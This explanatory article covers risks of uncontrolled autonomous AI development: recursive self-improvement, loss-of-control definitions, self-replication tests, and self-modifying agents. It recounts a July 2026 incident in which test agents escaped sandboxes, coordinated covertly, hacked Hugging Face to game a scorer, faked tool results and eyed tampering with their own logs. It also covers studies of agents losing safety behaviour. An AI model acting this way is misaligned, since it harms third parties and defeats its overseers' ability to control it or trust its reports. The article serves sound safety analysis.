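# Safeguards against uncontrolled autonomous AI development

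## What uncontrolled AI development means

Uncontrolled autonomous AI development occurs when AI systems build or improve other AI systems in a way that people can no longer direct, check or stop. For most of the field's history this was hypothetical, because people wrote the code, ran the experiments and read the results. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a code editor or a browser, now do a large part of that work. Their heaviest users include the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, report that people still set the direction of their research. It is less clear how much of the other work people still do and how well they can check what they no longer do themselves.

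### How developers build a frontier model

A model of this kind is a large network whose connection strengths, called weights, determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run the data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the training program adjusts the weights in response to mistakes. Post-training refines the result, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with evaluation (tests of what the model can do and how it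 behaves) until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, deploy it, and keep monitoring and updating it. A company can also deploy a model only internally, where its users may be the people building the next one.

The research around these stages determines what to train and how. Epoch AI, a research group, divides this work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the scheme to the company's own agents. In January 2026, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, their use had grown in every phase, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

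Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes much the same division of labour. Claude, the company's model, writes most of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. In one demonstration, Claude agents designed every experiment in a safety research project, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. So people still choose the goals and make the final judgement of results, but they don't do all of the judging. To measure how often Claude's coding sessions succeed, Anthropic has another Claude model grade them.

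### Recursive self-improvement

None of this is yet recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn, with little or no human involvement. The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

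The early steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, since they follow almost directly from the definition. The explosion is less certain, because each generation could improve on its predecessor only slightly or slowly, and the gains could shrink. Anthropic raises a version of this worry using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. However fast the design work goes, a training run still needs chips and electricity. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*).

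Current definitions are less demanding than Good's. His machine beats people at everything, whereas Anthropic's definition requires only a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and such a system might be poor at many other tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed outside standard, such as a suite of tests that its code must pass, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the standard. A company could therefore automate the making of its next model from end to end, against tests that never change, and have reached recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition but not by the survey's.

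Chen and colleagues also sort systems into three groups by who validates each improvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers they surveyed belong to the second group. Ordinary AI assistance belongs to the first. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a function, reads it and pastes it in is getting assistance, even if the programmer is working on the next version of that chatbot, because a person chose the goal and could have rejected the answer.

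Control over AI development could fail without anything as complete as recursive self-improvement. Scribner reports that some critics see the approaching milestone more as coding automation than as a sign of doom, which seems a fair description of what agents mostly do today.

### Four routes to uncontrolled development

Delegation is the least dramatic route to uncontrolled development. Developers hand over one task after another, each for a sensible reason, until nobody understands the whole process. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so human review becomes the bottleneck (at Anthropic it already has) and developers are tempted to review less. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes this among its loss scenarios as over-trust, in which the overseer stops scrutinising outputs because past performance has been good. A randomised trial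 with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, provides some experimental support. People corrected an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. The task was annotation, not AI research, but a reviewer facing a long stretch of generated code has a similar incentive. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This outcome counts as an accident because nobody intends it, even though somebody decides to take each step towards it.

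Drift is the erosion of safe behaviour as a side effect of self-modification, meaning an agent's changes to its own code, memory, tools or training. It can happen even under an attentive overseer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. On a separate safety test, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before this process and 54.4% with the stored strategies in its context. No attacker was involved, and the agent's weights had not changed. This result covers one agent on one test, but Shao and colleagues also measured a decline in safety in models that trained on self-generated data.

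Drift could compound across generations of models. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out how a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developer's intentions, might pass its misalignment on to the successors it helps to build. For the developer, this too would be an accident. The map assumes a highly capable system that already conceals its aims. It organises hypotheses and does not show that any such system exists.

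Unauthorised deployment means that agents run, or use computing power, for purposes that nobody at the developer approved. For example, an agent with permission to start training runs might launch an extra one, on the company's own chips and with valid credentials, because a better model would raise its score on the assigned task. In a real case, OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An unauthorised deployment is accidental if the agents' behaviour surprises everyone, and deliberate if an employee secretly sets them to work.

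In the remaining route, a copied or stolen model continues to improve outside the company, on machines that its developer cannot switch off. Thieves might take the weights, or the model might move them out without permission, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The model might also copy itself to another machine and run there, which is called self-replication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes at least one laboratory study in which a model, given the chance, copied weights to new servers after researchers had presented those weights as its own. The report's experts also judged that models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks, but their evidence ends before December 2025 and so covers models that are now old. Theft is deliberate, while self-exfiltration would ordinarily be an accident from the developer's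 side, unless someone had built or instructed the model to do it. The experts note that some people might do so out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be under less human control.

Which defences help depends partly on whether a failure is accidental or deliberate. Better security may prevent theft, for example, but it doesn't help when a reviewer has stopped reading the work they are supposed to check.

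### What counts as loss of control

Any of these routes could end in loss of control, but people disagree about what that phrase covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a review for the safety organisation Apollo Research, compares existing definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts only cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to a real incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The incident met the Code's definition but not the report's, because regaining control was simple.

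The researchers found no definition that policymakers could act on, so they turned to scenarios. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and kept the passages that explained in causal detail how a bad outcome might come about. Forty of these fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. Of those 12, four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The rest include a war and a cyberattack.

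From these they derived three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and stays below about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national-level threats. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with extinction. The scale is meant to measure both severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both, so their chart cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a minor harm that persists. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so none counts as deviation, though the deleted database presumably would. The vocabulary is still useful, because it lets people discuss such an incident without dismissing it or treating it as a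 step towards extinction.

The definitions all describe a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain, correct or stop an AI system. This differs from misalignment, because a misaligned system may remain under control if the safeguards around it work.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability. Most studies pointed towards danger but relied on artificial settings, and the two available studies of self-replication disagreed. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The verdict covers only active loss of control, where a system works against oversight, and not the passive kind, where people hand over decisions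 until oversight becomes impractical.

### What the concern borrows from cybersecurity

Unauthorised deployments and stolen weights are security breaches, and much of the vocabulary for handling them comes from computer security. An insider threat is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. The usual safeguard is least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its work requires, and Stix and colleagues recommend the same for AI systems. The nearest precedent for self-replication is the worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Defenders look for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an unfamiliar login or unexplained outgoing traffic. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, lists similar warning behaviours for AI, including copying weights to external servers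 and deleting successor models. In incident response, a security team contains a breach, removes its cause and restores service. OpenAI did something very similar in July 2026, when it shut down the container service it used for training and then restored it under tighter restrictions.

The comparison fails because the possible intruder is also the developer's product and does some of its work. A bank is better off after dismissing a dishonest clerk or clearing a worm from its computers, but a frontier developer that removes its agents withdraws what it sells and slows its own research. Agents may also be part of the defence. At Anthropic, Claude models write most new code and also do the automated review, so a blind spot they share could let the same flaw past both.

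Indicators of compromise also lose some of their value. Moving large files, starting jobs and editing training code would be suspicious in an ordinary office program, but a research agent does these things routinely, and approved and unapproved runs often differ only in their purpose. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, though this is a difference of degree, since some malware can detect an analyst's test machine. Security practice offers little help with delegation and drift, because neither involves a break-in.

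### Preventive safeguards and early-warning measures

A preventive safeguard is meant to stop uncontrolled development before it starts. Examples include cutting an agent off from machines it does not need and requiring a person's approval before a training run. Such safeguards take time and money before anything has gone wrong, so developers under competitive pressure have a reason to trim them. An early-warning measure is a test, indicator or report meant to warn of the danger while there is still time to act. It is usually less of a burden, but it cannot stop uncontrolled development by itself, and it fails if a model scores below its real ability or if testing lags behind the newest systems.

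A threshold connects the two. It is a stated level of capability or speed at which stronger safeguards are required. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own risk framework. It responded by confining Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the number of chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers offset about 85% of that decline by giving more chips to other models, and the total computing power used for reinforcement learning barely changed.

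## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had already assessed the risk of unauthorised deployment when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It had examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

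According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents had the means to finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to complete the work, or to appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Some of the evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

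METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", its term for an unauthorised one, but could not make it robust. A company that actively investigated would have found any deployment of significant size, and a high-priority effort would have shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Any company in METR's pilot could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so a fifth company with worse results could have dropped out without readers knowing.

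### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July incident to May, when the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May, one of them left a note for others on an internal service that supplied software packages, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet through the same service. Agents gained administrator access to the service in late June, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage. Testing resumed after security staff closed the hole they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages.

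The new tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, and 198 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets for several days of work, and intended each to work alone.

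On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.

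Some of this work extended to systems outside OpenAI. On 9 July, agents took over a customer's test environment at the cloud provider Modal, which gave them freer internet access. The next day, one found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Roughly 700 agents eventually took part in the attack, reaching dozens of servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports about 17,600 actions over five days.

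Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July, they gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, a group of linked computers that supported its virtual machines. A security alert that day led to the investigation that revealed what the agents had been doing. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

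### What the agents were after

The Decoder's early report, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's investigators reached a somewhat different view after spending six days at OpenAI and reviewing about 1,300 transcripts. Of 100 agents they examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the automated scorer worked, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the investigators tried to identify each agent's main motive, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The two aims often overlapped, so this ranking is less certain than the finding that nearly all the agents wanted to pass the test.

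Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. They wanted to understand the scorer because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly inferred that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

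Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to social engineering. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

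GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis behind these findings because the transcripts were too long for three investigators to read. The agents made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the judgements about motive, since the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them.

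### Which safeguards were missing

OpenAI had tested the sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the agents worked, but they failed because the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. Scribner reports that independent security researchers also broke into OpenAI in July, using Anthropic's Claude, so the company's defences may have had wider weaknesses.

A breach of the sandbox might have mattered less if other safeguards had been running. OpenAI had left out the system prompts, automatic reviewers and safety classifiers that restrain its public products. This can make sense in a capability test, because a classifier that blocks hacking also prevents testers from measuring how well a model can hack. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a program that reads the chain of thought and alerts staff need not interfere with the measurement. OpenAI's monitors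 were not running on these evaluations either.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This second claim is weaker because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this sort of behaviour. METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so METR did not check either result.

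The earliest missed chance required no new technology. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a faulty service with an open security hole, which it was, and allowed the evaluations to restart.

The agents also lacked a good way to stop. During the attack, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

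### How the incident fits the four routes

The break-in most closely fits unauthorised deployment, though for OpenAI it was an accident. People had approved the agents' launch, but not what the agents then did with the company's computers or anyone else's. OpenAI does not describe any agent copying model weights out of the company. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers while the model apparently stayed where it was, so this is a different problem from self-exfiltration.

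The incident also involved something like drift. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. The agents had not modified themselves, however, and OpenAI's own reinforcement learning seems to have caused much of the change. Delegation is easier to identify in METR's investigation of the attack than in the attack itself, because people had to rely on AI summaries they could only partly check.

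METR's spring assessment was fairly accurate. The agents started something substantial and kept it going for days, but they lost access once people understood what was happening. However, the investigation of 5 July suggests that an active search may miss a rogue deployment if the searchers think they are repairing a package server.

The incident is much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because the agents were trying to pass a hacking test, not build a successor. Since the test called for hacking, it is a poor guide to how often an agent doing ordinary research would attack another company. It is still relevant that agents had already begun to evade restrictions during training and that they later gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Such access would be more serious if the agents' assigned task were to train the next model.

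### Over-persistence or a warning of worse

One reading is that the agents persisted too long with a task they could not complete. OpenAI called the main one a "highly-persistent internal model", and as agents used more reasoning effort, some turned to riskier strategies. Little in the transcripts suggests an aim beyond the test. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing, or risked a permanent crash, to run experiments for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. They often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. If this reading is right, better tasks and training in when to stop should help a lot.

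OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident a "warning shot", because agents got around technical controls and took dangerous actions that no person had directed. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Some evidence in the transcripts supports this more worrying view. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results. The faked results that METR found were small, obvious tests intended to fool the scorer, but falsified records could also mislead a human overseer.

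Over-persistence is probably the better explanation for the agents' behavior, but it is not very reassuring. Trying to pass a test was enough to lead agents to collect resources that had no direct connection with it. Of the 100 agents METR examined, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any goal. Whether this behavior is a sign of worse to come depends partly on what the same agents would do with more at stake or a better chance of hiding, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

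### Disclosures and a lawsuit

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

OpenAI also began to publish other cases, starting with six in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Such a list includes only cases the company has found, so a longer list may mean that agents are behaving worse or that monitoring has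 improved.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious. Its own work at OpenAI shows both the value and the limits of such investigations. OpenAI supplied unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. But it chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the attack on its own research cluster, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions with the aim of not discouraging other developers from inviting investigators.

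California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

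Much of the argument may depend on what OpenAI could have expected. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him describing it as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. METR's spring report partly supports that reply, since it documents dozens of incidents across the major companies. Those incidents may also help California, because misbehaviour that was already common is harder to call unforeseeable, and OpenAI's own staff had seen agents using a message board in May.

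## Laboratory tests of agents that copy or rewrite themselves

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model behind them apparently stayed on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could switch it off. If a model copied itself to someone else's machines, its developer could no longer do that. If a model rewrote itself, its developer might no longer know what it was running. Some proposals would ban both abilities outright. Most of the evidence about these abilities so far comes from laboratory tests, and the results depend a good deal on how much help the researchers gave.

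### Breaking self-replication into stages

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, divides self-replication into four stages. A model has to obtain its own weights, obtain a computer that can run them, install a working copy there, and keep its access to that computer. The institute's RepliBench benchmark (2025) contains 20 evaluations of the skills these stages require. In one type of task, the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing time from a cloud provider. All the tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and the institute keeps the details of the riskier ones private.

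Models usually attempt each task ten times, and the score is the proportion of attempts that succeed. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

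To replicate, a model would have to complete all four stages without anyone noticing, so an average of 60% is less alarming than it looks. With an independent 60% chance at each stage, a model would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failed attempt would give somebody a chance to spot it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. At that point, AISI had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. However, the models tested are now more than a year old, and AISI thinks its methods may generally underestimate what models can do.

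### Copying on request

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced a more dramatic result in 2024, writing that frontier AI systems had already passed the "self-replicating red line". They tested two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which were weaker than the best models of the time. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, the Llama model produced a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials and the Qwen model did so in 90%. The critique also found some gaps in the study's statistics.

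A bigger problem is that the researchers had given the agents the files and told them to copy themselves, which put the agents past the first stage of the institute's chain and much of the second. The remaining work is close to ordinary system administration, since the agent has to copy some files, start a program and check that it responds. The finding that fairly weak models could do this work is still useful, because a thief or a careless user could provide what the researchers did.

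Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, later ran replication tests on several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, concluded that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly considered the research valuable but thought the outcome might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

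### Worms on household devices

The newest results concern much smaller models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether an AI worm could spread across cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Both work at Anthropic, but the worm would use an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

Such devices have very little memory. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers got around this by splitting a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model has 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), too many for any single box, but the 15 boxes together could run it slowly. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight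 of nine types of hardware.

For the replication test, the researchers built a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Based on how quickly small models had improved, Zhou and Freeman estimated that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Small replicators might be possible soon after.

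Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the researchers had set the experiment up to succeed and it still "failed to demonstrate the headline". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the worms, the worms had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

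The missing passwords are a more serious objection than the instruction to spread, because getting into a machine is often the hard part. Many cheap devices are poorly secured, but the experiment did not measure how many a worm could enter. A test of what criminals could do may reasonably include the instruction, since whoever writes a worm intends it to spread, but the test then provides no evidence about what a model would do unprompted. The forecast is for success in this simplified test, and it assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate.

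Even so, the worm has an easier route than the one RepliBench mostly tests. It uses an open-weight model, so it does not have to steal the weights, and it takes over other people's devices, so it does not have to pay a cloud provider or pass its identity checks. It still has to install a working copy on an unfamiliar machine, which the leading models of 2025 struggled to do, so GLM-5.2's success is notable even on an unsecured network.

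Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to spread slowly, doubling every few days, but to be hard to eradicate because it has no central point to shut off. It could not train a better model on 15 TV boxes, which can barely run the existing one. The chips in data centres would be a more valuable target, and Zhou and Freeman cite earlier work in which agents scanned a cluster of these chips, exploited a flaw and copied model weights to another machine.

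Nolan reports an experiment in which researchers let small models write notes for the copies that came after them. The first generation succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time, while the best later generation reached 84%. This result blurs the distinction between copying and improving, because later copies did better even though notes do not change a model's weights.

### An agent that edits its own code

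The Darwin Gödel Machine makes this kind of accumulation systematic. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. Schmidhuber's program would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI agent because, for example, the value of a new tool depends on how a particular model uses it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark that tests whether the agent's change helped.

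The process starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a surrounding program. The program gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. This program is the "own code" that the agent edits, while the model's weights never change.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of existing agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a feature that might help, and adds it to its own code. This produces a new agent, which attempts ten benchmark tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more, and in the SWE-bench experiment the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. The system archives any version that works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, and discards the rest.

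Weaker versions stay in the archive because useful ones may descend from them. In one run, the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored below their own parents. Zhang and colleagues also tried the process without an archive, always building on the latest version, and found that one bad change made later progress harder. In another comparison, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the modifications, and the gains tapered off quickly. This is the best evidence that the agents became better at making improvements as well as at the benchmark.

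After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, which tests fixing problems in existing software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, so some of the apparent gain probably came from picking a version that happened to suit those tasks. But much of the improvement was real, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved program solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original program.

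The agents made changes that a competent programmer might make. They learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a specific piece of text, and to make several attempts at a task before using another model to choose the best. But some versions raised a score without doing the underlying task. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents.

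The system is still some way from recursive self-improvement. It did not train a new model and could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. By Chen and colleagues' definition, it performs bounded self-refinement, because the benchmark stays fixed.

Later systems have loosened some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

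### Losing safety behaviour by accident

A coding score does not measure whether an agent has also become more willing to do harm. Shao and colleagues looked for this change, which they call "misevolution". They studied four parts of an agent that can change: model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps it uses to do a task). In one of their experiments, a coding agent refused fewer harmful requests after it had stored strategies from past work.

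To study changes in weights, Shao and colleagues let two small models train on tasks the models had generated themselves, and tested their safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, and the researchers observed that this could happen even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also tested an agent that operates a computer and had trained on tasks built around its own recent failures. It lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

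Changes in memory could have more sudden effects. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

The team also gave leading models invented memories of past experiences in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback in those memories, at the expense of the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested breathing deeply. None of the models behaved unsafely without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the 60% figure measures how easily a misleading history can sway a model, and such histories may be much rarer in practice.

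The workflow experiment is the most relevant to the Darwin Gödel Machine. An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging a coding agent's steps to improve its score. It settled on three independent attempts followed by a step that chose among them, which looks harmless and resembles a design that the Darwin Gödel Machine also discovered. Yet the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The choosing step tended to select detailed answers, and in one case it picked a program with working malicious communications over one that only simulated them. The original agent was already unsafe and the new workflow made it worse, but a developer who watched only the coding score would have seen an improvement.

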